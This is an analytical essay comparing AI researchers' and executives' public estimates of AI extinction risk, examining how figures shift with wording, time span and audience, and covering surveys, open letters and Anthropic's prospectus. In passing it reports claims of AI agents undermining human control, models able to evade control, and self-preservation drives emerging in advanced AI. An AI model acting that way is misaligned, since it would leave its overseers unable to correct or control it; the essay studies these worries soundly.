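On 9 September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning, the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), Hinton answered that nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%. The interviewer chose the number, the outcome and the ten-year period, so although Hinton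 rejected 1%, he might also have accepted 5% or 30% as reasonable.

If he meant the figure literally, the danger had become more concentrated. For a risk spread evenly over time:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 / years)

By this formula, a 10 to 20% risk over 30 years is 0.35 to 0.74% a year, and a 10% risk over ten years is 1.05% a year. The annual risk would have risen by a factor of 1.4 to 3.

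Hinton has changed his mind about the timing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) that he said in the *Newsnight* interview that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. Fortune reported that he had already told CBS in 2025 that AI had developed faster than he expected and that human-level AI could arrive within ten years.

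He may not think extinction is any more likely overall. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that the chance was 10 to 20% over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). This fits his September answer if most of the danger falls in the next ten years. He could believe, for example, that there's a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another 5% after that. A careless journalist could have written that his estimate had doubled in a month, when he was just talking about a longer period. (A summary by Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*, has yet another version, a 20% chance of catastrophic outcomes within 20 years. It is undated, so it has no place in the sequence.)

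The time left had shrunk, but over the past year Hinton had also become slightly more hopeful about building AI that cares about people, according to the Israeli news site סרוגים in *“אבי הבינה המלאכותית” מזהיר*. These changes may have offset each other in his view of the risk.

Hinton may also have little interest in adjusting the number. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research. Hinton told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. Axios similarly notes that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If Hinton chose "10 to 20%" because it alarms people about the right amount, he can keep using it even if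 his beliefs change. He has used it for more than two years, which is good evidence that his message is stable but much weaker evidence that his belief is.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano published his April 2023 estimates because people had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. The post separates death from other bad futures, and it also separates two kinds of takeover. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows that his 22% probability of AI takeover consisted of 15% for takeover by AI systems that people build and 7% for cases where those systems stay under control but build smarter ones that later take over. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he advised readers not to defer even to that number.

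On the podcast, Christiano said there was maybe a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and that the overall chance of doom was "maybe" up to 50-50 shortly after AI reaches human level. This led to two contradictory headlines on 3 May. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) gave the first figure in its headline and both in the article, while The Independent's headline gave a 50% chance of "doom". The 50% corresponds to the 46% in his post, which includes futures where people survive but ruin their prospects. When a reader asked whether he had changed his mind, Christiano explained that the 10 to 20% was for irreversibly losing control of AI, and that the higher number was for humanity messing up its future by any route. Online tables still list him at 50%.

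Christiano published new figures on 9 September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These estimates imply that he expects the risk to grow: if the world gets through the first year, it averages about 6% a year over the following two.

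A newspaper could report that Christiano's estimate has fallen from 22% to 15%, but the 22% had no deadline and the 15% covers only three years. To compare them, one would need to know how likely he thinks it is that powerful AI arrives in time to cause a disaster by September 2029:

15% = P(powerful AI in time) × P(loss of control, given powerful AI)

If he puts the first factor at 60%, the second is 25%, close to his old 22%. If he puts the first at 30%, the second is 50%, which would mean he has become far more pessimistic about the technology itself. Either is possible, because he says only that full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years.

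His opinion about the near future has changed, and he explains why more clearly than most people on the public record who have changed their minds. He writes that he "now" believes there is a meaningful risk in the very near term because of the recent growth in AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He also says that public evidence from recent incidents shows that AI agents undermining human control is not just a theoretical possibility.

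The type of view is hard to code. Christiano calls the 2026 figures "all-things-considered", which on the EA Forum would mean that he had taken other people's opinions into account. But in 2023 he used the same phrase when a reader asked whether his estimates accounted for efforts to prevent disaster, so he may mean only that the 2026 figures account for those efforts.

In 2026, as in 2023, Christiano warned readers not to expect much precision, writing that he didn't claim to have a model that produces "precise or stable estimates". Press coverage left out much of this caution. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* leads with the possibility that AI could kill most people, which his statement made conditional on building superintelligence without better alignment and then losing control of it. The article also omits the 4% and 15% figures,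 the only parts of the statement that can be compared with 2023.

### Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun

Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for their work on neural networks. Bengio changed his mind in 2023, at about the same time as Hinton, and GZERO Media describes the change as an epiphany. He has explained that researchers expected AI to take decades or centuries, and that it might now take just a few years. He also said in 2023 that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry, and that nobody had.

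Bengio's 20% rested on several inputs, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a probability above 50% that either AI or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these two gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else, perhaps the chance that such an attack fails. Because these inputs are known, readers can work out what should change the estimate. If Bengio now thinks human-level AI within a decade is 80% likely and nothing else has changed, his 20% should have become 32%.

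*Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that dangerous models able to evade human control were on the horizon, and that he has called the current path Russian roulette with humanity. He gave no probability with either remark. His tone hasn't softened, but the 20% estimate that lists attribute to him is more than three years old, and he could give warnings this strong whether his estimate is now 10%, 20% or 60%.

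LeCun's public statements have consistently put the risk near zero. In 2023, Bove reported that he called it "utterly impossible" for AI to develop dangerous and uncontrollable abilities overnight. That is narrower than a claim about extinction, since AI could also become dangerous slowly. By April 2024, lists put his estimate below 0.01%, with the explanation that AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Someone else may have derived the number from that comparison. In December 2024, the Guardian reported him as saying that AI "could actually save humanity from extinction". A table updated in October 2026 still puts him below 0.01%, but it dates the figure to April 2024, so it doesn't show whether he has changed his mind since.

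The asteroid comparison also implies a much lower risk than 0.01%. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million, a hundredth of 0.01%. LeCun's estimate could rise from just under one in a million to just under one in ten thousand without changing his entry on a list that has him below 0.01%. For most practical purposes, though, both figures mean that he isn't worried.

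Bengio thinks people exaggerate the divide and that he and LeCun differ partly over the time frame, according to GZERO Media. But timing can't explain much of the gap between Bengio's 20% and LeCun's 0.01%, a factor of 2,000. If they agreed about everything else, LeCun would have to put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 0.025%, compared with Bengio's 50%. That is hard to believe of somebody who has spent his career trying to build more intelligent machines. They must also disagree about what such machines would do, or how easily people could control them.

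### Dario Amodei and Elon Musk

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on a podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be 10 to 25%. His estimate included failures of the technology itself, misuse by people or states, and conflicts that AI might provoke. In September 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

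His later figure of 25% isn't necessarily an increase. It is above 17.5%, the middle of his first range, but it was already within that range, and the outcome had become vaguer. Things can go really, really badly without a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, so the second question may well deserve the higher answer. One public table still gives his estimate as 10 to 25% and dates it to September 2025, the month he told Axios 25%.

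In September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies and governments to coordinate on how fast the technology develops. This changed his stated position on policy, but we can't infer a new probability from it. A person can keep the same 25% estimate and still want to slow down because he now thinks the danger is closer. If he expects companies to follow his advice, his overall estimate might even fall while he grows more worried about what would happen if they didn't.

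Musk's estimates have varied little. In March 2024 he said AI might end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was about 10 or 20%. In February 2025 he said on a podcast that the chance of annihilation was 20%. Axios still described him in September 2026 as having put the risk "as high as 20%", while some tables list his estimate as 10 to 30%.

Musk took his 2024 range from Hinton, so a list that puts both men at 10 to 20% contains Hinton's estimate and Musk's endorsement of it. Musk's apparent rise to 20% may also reflect how he was quoted, because the upper end of a range makes a better headline than the range itself. Amodei, too, began with a range and later gave its upper end. Musk offered no reason for moving from 10 or 20% to 20%, and the difference is too small to need one.

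### Dan Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has reported the largest increase in p(doom) on the public record. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as writing in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, and that two years earlier it had been around 20%.

Both numbers come from the same remark, so the first is his recollection of his 2021 view, not an estimate recorded at the time. People misremember their old opinions, sometimes to match their current ones and sometimes to make a better story of how they changed. In the remark, he also doesn't define "doom", give a time span or say what changed his mind.

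Hendrycks's estimate of the probability of doom rose from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023. His odds went from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a 16-fold increase. If he was estimating the same thing both times, the evidence he saw in between would have to be 16 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't to justify the change. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in that period and companies began racing each other in earnest, but thousands of other researchers saw the same events, and the average estimate in the AI Impacts surveys hardly moved between 2022 and 2023. Hendrycks may have known more or thought harder about the risk than they did. He may also have adopted a broader definition of doom.

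### The changes side by side

| Person | Earlier statement | Later statement | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Danger 30 to 50 years away (before 2023) | Danger much closer (spring 2023) | New evidence |
| Hinton | About 10%, catastrophe (2023) | 10 to 20%, extinction (December 2024) | Different question; any rise is unexplained |
| Hinton | Above 50% (June 2024) | 10 to 20% (same answer) | Different type of view |
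| Hinton | 10 to 20% within 30 years (December 2024) | 10% within ten years "not unreasonable" (September 2026) | Different question; new evidence on timing |
| Bengio | AI decades or centuries away (before 2023) | About 20%, catastrophe (2023) | New evidence |
| LeCun | "Utterly impossible" for AI to become uncontrollable overnight (2023) | Extinction less likely than from an asteroid (2024) | Different question; no sign of a change |
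| Amodei | 10 to 25%, catastrophe for civilisation (2023) | 25%, "really, really badly" (2025) | Different question; any rise is unexplained |
| Musk | About 10 or 20% (2024) | 20% (2025) | Unexplained, and small |
| Christiano | 10 to 20%, takeover with most people dead (2023) | Up to 50%, doom (same interview) | Different question |
| Christiano | 22%, takeover at any time (2023) | 15%, loss of control within three years (2026) | Different question; new evidence on timing |
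| Hendrycks | About 20% (2021, from memory) | Above 80% (2023) | Unexplained |

Hinton's and Christiano's numbers each vary most within a single conversation, so those differences can't be changes of mind. The clearest changes of mind are about when the danger will arrive. Hinton and Bengio both say that AI has progressed faster than they once expected, and Christiano cites the recent growth in AI capabilities as one reason to think the danger is near.

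Only Musk and Hendrycks have come close to answering the same question twice, and neither explained why his number changed. The public record therefore makes it much easier to show that an apparent change of view isn't real than to measure one that is.

### Who gets onto the record

These people are not a random sample, because journalists and list-makers record those who speak often, hold strong opinions, or have a good story about changing their minds. In January 2026, a newsletter was still reporting Hendrycks's jump, under a heading about a researcher who had quadrupled his estimate. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, said 70% in 2023 and 70 to 80% in 2025, and that small change made no headlines. A researcher who has privately put the risk at 3% since 2016 would not appear in these records.

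Some well-known people are also missing from lists of estimates because they prefer not to give a number. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes warnings from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, but neither passage gives the speaker's own probability. Even a large change in their views would not show up on these lists.

Experts who give estimates more often will usually look less consistent, even if their underlying opinions haven't changed. Suppose two researchers' estimates both vary from day to day with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and one gives two interviews while the other gives twenty. On average, the first researcher's highest and lowest answers will be about 11 points apart, and the second's about 37.

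The bias can also work the other way, because people who talk to the press every month may settle on a stock phrase, as Hinton seems to have done with his 10 to 20%, and repeat it to avoid having to explain why their number changed. Frequent speakers' stated views may therefore vary more or less than their colleagues', and their records alone aren't enough to tell which.

A fairer record would start with a list of people chosen before anyone knows what they will say, such as every researcher who signed a particular statement or gave a keynote at a particular conference. Someone would ask them all the same question every year, with a fixed outcome and time span, and ask separately for their independent impression and their all-things-considered view. The record would give people whose answers stayed the same as much weight as those who changed their minds.

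## The same people before different audiences

A person can say different things about extinction to different audiences, even if her beliefs stay the same. A researcher might give a frank number on her blog, give a vaguer warning to a parliamentary committee, and say nothing about the risk to a customer. A survey can't detect this because all its respondents are addressing the same audience, and lists of p(doom) figures rarely include the audience for each figure.

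### Two opposite suspicions

Critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. The warnings might also lead frightened governments to write safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse Dario Amodei of overhyping the risks to help his company. Amodei replied that his concerns are genuine, and that people can already check some of his claims. In September 2026, President Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

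Others suspect that staff and executives understate the danger. A researcher may worry about looking like a crank or losing her job, and an executive may not want to scare off customers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to escape this kind of pressure.

The two suspicions lead to different predictions:

| Comparison | If companies exaggerate | If insiders understate |
|---|---|---|
| Private talk and public statements | Less worried in private | More worried in private |
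| Anonymous and named estimates | Anonymous ones are lower | Anonymous ones are higher |
| People who leave the companies | Some admit the danger was hype | They sound more alarmed than before |
| Researchers with nothing to sell | Less worried than company staff | At least as worried as company staff say they are |

The AI Impacts surveys offer a rough check of the last prediction, since they probably underrepresent the leading companies relative to universities. The mean extinction estimate in 2024 was about 18%, in the middle of the 10 to 25% that Amodei gave in 2023 for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The two questions differ, and the companies' warnings may have influenced academics. But the median academic already gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance in 2016, long before any company sold chatbots.

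Both suspicions could also be true of the same company. It could exaggerate how powerful its next model will be and understate the chance of losing control of it, since both would help sales. Evidence that a company oversells its products therefore doesn't show that it overstates the risk of extinction.

### Sam Altman from 2015 to 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken about the dangers of AI to many kinds of audience. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his personal blog. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he discussed the need for regulation and said superhuman machines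 were probably still decades away.

Altman compared AI with other threats and did not estimate the probability that it would cause extinction. If he had put every other extinction risk below 1%, AI would have been the greatest threat whether he put its risk at 2% or 60%.

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI critic Gary Marcus (Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, has the full hearing). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, read Altman the 2015 sentence and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. The blog post makes clear that this was wrong, but Altman didn't correct him. He replied that there would be an impact on jobs and that he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future (CNN, 2023).

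Marcus then pointed out to the senators that Altman's worst fear probably wasn't unemployment, and that Altman had never told them what it was. Altman said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," but he still didn't mention extinction.

Six days later, Altman and two colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. It argued for international oversight and referred to "the possibility of existential risk". On 30 May he signed a public statement that explicitly mentioned extinction. His beliefs could hardly have changed much in two weeks, so the setting probably explains most of the difference. Blumenthal had offered him a comfortable answer, and rejecting it would have meant contradicting the chairman on camera.

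| Date | Audience | Main dangers Altman named |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Readers of his blog | A threat to humanity's existence |
| 16 May 2023 | US senators | Lost jobs, then "significant harm to the world" |
| 22 May 2023 | Readers of OpenAI's website | Existential risk |
| 30 May 2023 | The public, in a joint statement | Extinction |
| September 2024 | Readers of his essay *The Intelligence Age* | Disruption to jobs |
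| June 2025 | Readers of his essay *The Gentle Singularity* | AI that doesn't do what people want, concentrated power |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council | Losing control of the future, concentrated power |

In his 2024 and 2025 essays, Altman promised enormous prosperity and didn't discuss extinction. He had far more to sell by then than in 2015, so if he exaggerated danger to advertise his products, these essays would have been a natural place to do it.

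He told governments at the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He explained that AI might move too fast for people to follow what is happening or intervene (The New Republic, *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*). A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In the same speech he cautioned against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism" and promised a "middle path" (Mint, *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026).

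These statements don't contradict each other, because AI could eliminate jobs, concentrate power and kill everyone. But none of them includes a probability, so a reader can't tell whether Altman was more worried in 2026 than in 2015. Which danger he mentions has varied a great deal, and the hearing suggests that he will let an audience believe he is less worried than he has said elsewhere.

### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

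On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In posts reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, and wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

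Coxon also said that this was no marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. He had worked at both companies and could have heard both versions. But he named nobody and gave no example, and someone who resigns in alarm may remember his colleagues' fears better than their reassurances. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised what was at stake, which makes his statement about "the people building AI" sound too broad.

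Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and his own estimate was more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low, as the company's latest Risk Report said, but that he worried about superintelligence that might arise when AI improves itself.

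Hubinger's post and the Risk Report are consistent because they are about different AI systems. Readers would learn from the report that Anthropic considers its models fairly safe, and from the headlines that its alignment chief fears human extinction, but anyone who saw only one would miss the other view.

Some reports changed Hubinger's estimate when they repeated it. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about the resignation, paddo (2026) gives it as over 10% "this decade". Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036, but this decade ends in December 2030, so the same 10% implies more than double the annual risk, about 2.4% instead of about 1.05%. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) kept the ten years but left out the word "all", writing that AI could kill "humans", which is far more likely than AI killing all humans.

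In an earlier online discussion, a commenter reported that Hubinger had been at 80% about a year before, and mentioned that he now worked at Anthropic. The 80% is second-hand, and the comment gives neither an outcome nor a time span, so comparing it with his later estimate can't establish that he softened his public statements because of his job. He could consistently believe that AI has an 80% chance of eventually ending in some kind of disaster and a 15% chance of killing everyone by 2036.

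He also gave a lower bound, "more than 10%", which is consistent with an estimate of 12% or 60%. A lower bound lets an employee give a serious warning without revealing how worried he is, so it is poor evidence that he has become less worried.

Hubinger's estimate was his own, although he wrote "we". Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier said that views inside the company ranged widely, from very pessimistic to optimistic. According to paddo, several colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate", and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Neither remark shows how many employees would put the chance of extinction at 10%.

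Coxon's posts had reached 100 million people by 10 September, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Axios reported that many people dismissed Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder by a company about to sell shares or fear marketing by the same company. These explanations make opposite assumptions about how warnings affect a share price. The marketing theory fits Coxon particularly badly, since he quit the company he was supposedly promoting and asked for a possible ban on making models more capable. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) says that David Sacks, an investor close to Trump, wanted the share sale paused until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, which would be a strange result for an advertising campaign.

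His departure also fits the prediction that people sound more alarmed once they leave, as does Hinton's. But the news is more likely to cover such cases. A researcher who quits because she finds her colleagues' fears silly probably wouldn't reach 100 million people, so the lack of famous people who left and called the danger hype is only weak evidence for the prediction.

### Laboratory staff on camera

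Later that month Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released video interviews with people who work or used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It recorded 22 interviews and initially published 12, according to the Czech technology site Smartmania.

The interviewees told the public that their fears were real. In *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report on the project carried by the Jerusalem Post, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%, which he called "ridiculously high". Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half and compared it to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

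Irving no longer works for either company and gave a much higher figure than Nanda, who still works for one of them. This is consistent with employment making people understate the risk, but two people are too few to establish a pattern. Nanda, like Hubinger, also gave only a lower bound, so his answer is compatible with Irving's 50%. Nanda gave his answer under his own name, which shows that employees can speak publicly about extinction without resigning first.

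The interviews can't show what typical staff believe. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade acknowledges all this in its FAQ and also says there that it broadly agrees with Coxon. The only interviewee with a background at Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who has been Palisade's executive director.

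All 22 interviews could have come from a small minority of researchers. Suppose the three companies employed 5,000 researchers and only 2% of them thought extinction at least 10% likely. That would still be 100 people. Palisade finding nobody would have been informative, but we can't tell from 22 interviews whether 2% or 60% of the companies' researchers hold this view.

Several interviewees criticized their employers, which is better evidence of sincerity than their insistence that they weren't marketing anything, because someone who was marketing something would also deny it. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the leading companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded", a description that would not help OpenAI's marketing.

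### What Anthropic tells investors

A company that plans to sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus that lists "risk factors", and investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as did a draft that Reuters reported on in late September.

DMNews quotes the full sentence, which begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers," and also attributes the concerns to regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. They are concerned that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic gives no probability or date, and it doesn't quite say that it believes the risk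 is real.

Hubinger used the words "we really do earnestly believe", but Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that "concerns have been raised". A company could use the investor wording whether it put the probability of extinction at 0.01% or 50%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company downplays the danger "quite a lot".

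Securities law gives companies a reason to list even remote dangers, because investors may sue over an omitted risk but can hardly complain about an unnecessary warning. A prospectus is therefore weak evidence of a company's sincere estimate, although people sometimes treat it as more honest than publicity because lying in it is illegal. Anthropic's lawyers might have included the sentence only because employees had been saying the same thing in public and leaving it out would have looked bad.

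But other companies face the same law and have not written anything similar. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. The length of its risk factors means little by itself. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, but most of those words are about ordinary matters such as competition and computing costs, and the risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, run to 50,400. However, Anthropic's lawyers did not describe the danger purely as lawsuits and new regulations, although they could have.

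Before the prospectus appeared, a small website, The State of AI, predicted that they would do this, because securities law has no settled language for a disaster that would also kill the investors. The prediction was partly right. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning from the prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

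Investors still bought $81.3 billion of shares in November, and the price closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. They may have taken the warning seriously and bought anyway. Extinction would make every investment worthless, so an investor who believed in a 10% risk would have no financial reason to prefer another company's shares to Anthropic's.

Anthropic has also given different audiences different descriptions of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. The physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark accuses its leaders of warning the public that such systems could cause extinction while boasting to prospective investors that the systems are a competitive advantage. Mowshowitz likewise reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also tells investors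 that models could pass on flaws that are difficult to detect or fix. The two descriptions don't conflict, because a technology can be both profitable and dangerous. Tegmark's complaint is about Anthropic's conduct, which could be reckless even if the company describes the risk accurately.

### Anonymous answers

Anonymity should remove some of the pressure to sound sensible or to protect an employer, but not necessarily all of it. After Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, one specialist recalled feeling uneasy about another survey of AI-risk researchers the previous year, even though they believed it was anonymous. The specialist was giving 65% to events that they expected reputable colleagues to put at only 10%, and worried about making themselves or their community look weird. They gave their real estimates anyway.

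The same specialist had noticed a stronger effect in conversation. They had twice given unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a huge scale) when talking to people who might be put off by high numbers. They hadn't meant to, and noticed only afterwards. This is one person's memory, and the estimates were about timing rather than extinction, but it shows how someone could soften an estimate without lying or even realising it.

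If most specialists did this in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than named statements do, but no such pattern is obvious. In a separate survey of 75 specialists, published around the same time as Bensinger's, the median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. Bensinger's question was narrower, covering only AI systems that don't do what people intended, but the estimates were still higher, with a median of 30% and a mean of about 40%. The results of these two anonymous surveys differed by more than many public figures' estimates do.

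One possible reason for the gap is that respondents knew who was asking. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism, and he acknowledged that some people might have shifted their answers towards his. MIRI staff also made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in his survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. But colleagues alone don't explain the gap, because Bensinger's median was still 26% after excluding MIRI staff and people who named no employer.

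The other survey also used a different answer format, a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Anonymous respondents are shielded from public reaction, but they can still respond to hints about what the surveyor expects.

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares what the same AI experts say about extinction in private and in public. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. It could recruit researchers first and then, just before they answer, tell a random half that their names will appear beside their estimates and the other half that they won't. If answers were as spread out as in the AI Impacts surveys, about 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of five percentage points. According to Smartmania, 1,489 people answered the extinction question in AI Impacts'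 2024 survey, so finding 600 shouldn't be difficult. Some of the people told they would be named would probably drop out, and the study would have to report how many.

### What a signature shows

Open letters are another way for researchers and executives to state a position, and they have the advantage that everyone signs the same words. Four letters have signatures from many of the field's best-known people.

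| Letter | What its signatories wanted | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | To make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio |
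| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | To give society the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks | Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki |

A signature on the extinction statement shows that the signatory takes the risk seriously, or at least wants people to think so, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. The statement puts extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of nuclear war causing an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a thousand. Someone who agreed with him and thought AI just as dangerous could sign with a p(doom) of 0.1%, and so could someone whose p(doom) was 90%.

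Not signing a letter is even weaker evidence of a person's views. Hinton didn't sign the pause letter in March, but only weeks later he left Google to warn about AI, and by the end of May he had signed the extinction statement.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed neither the pause letter nor the 2025 call for a ban, the two letters that would have restricted their companies. Amodei did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but its signatories asked for the option to slow down and, according to the Greek business site Insider.gr, warned that competition puts intense pressure on any company that slows down alone. Whatever his p(doom), an executive could prefer such letters because they let him look responsible while giving up little, or because he sincerely believes that other countries would ignore a ban and make it fail.

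People can sign a letter that asks for a lot without committing themselves to anything. Musk signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. He may have believed that a pause was wise if everyone joined and pointless otherwise.

Some people also sign letters for reasons that have little to do with the headline. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signatories of the pause letter and asked those willing to talk why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). The interviewees read and approved the descriptions of their views, which makes misrepresentation less likely.

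Relatively few of the early signatories interviewed saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Many worried about how fast Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were racing to release products, and many doubted that a six-month pause would happen or achieve much. They signed to draw attention to the problem or to slow the race. Early signatories who agree to an interview may not be typical of the tens of thousands who signed later, but a newspaper that assumed every signatory believed AI might kill us all would have been wrong about many of them.

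## Whether the numbers fit the reasons given for them

A researcher could give the same p(doom) every year, in every wording and to every audience, and it might still not follow from her other beliefs. Suppose she says that AI will never have goals of its own, that people will always be able to switch it off, and that it has a 40% chance of wiping out humanity. Unless she expects people to use AI to kill each other, her estimate doesn't fit her other two claims. Nobody can spot such a mismatch from the number alone, so a test of fit has to start with the reasons.

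### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI about the beliefs behind their concern, or their lack of it. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and roughly one in ten replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements, which Field based on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Six of the nine bear directly on catastrophe:

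| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
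| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

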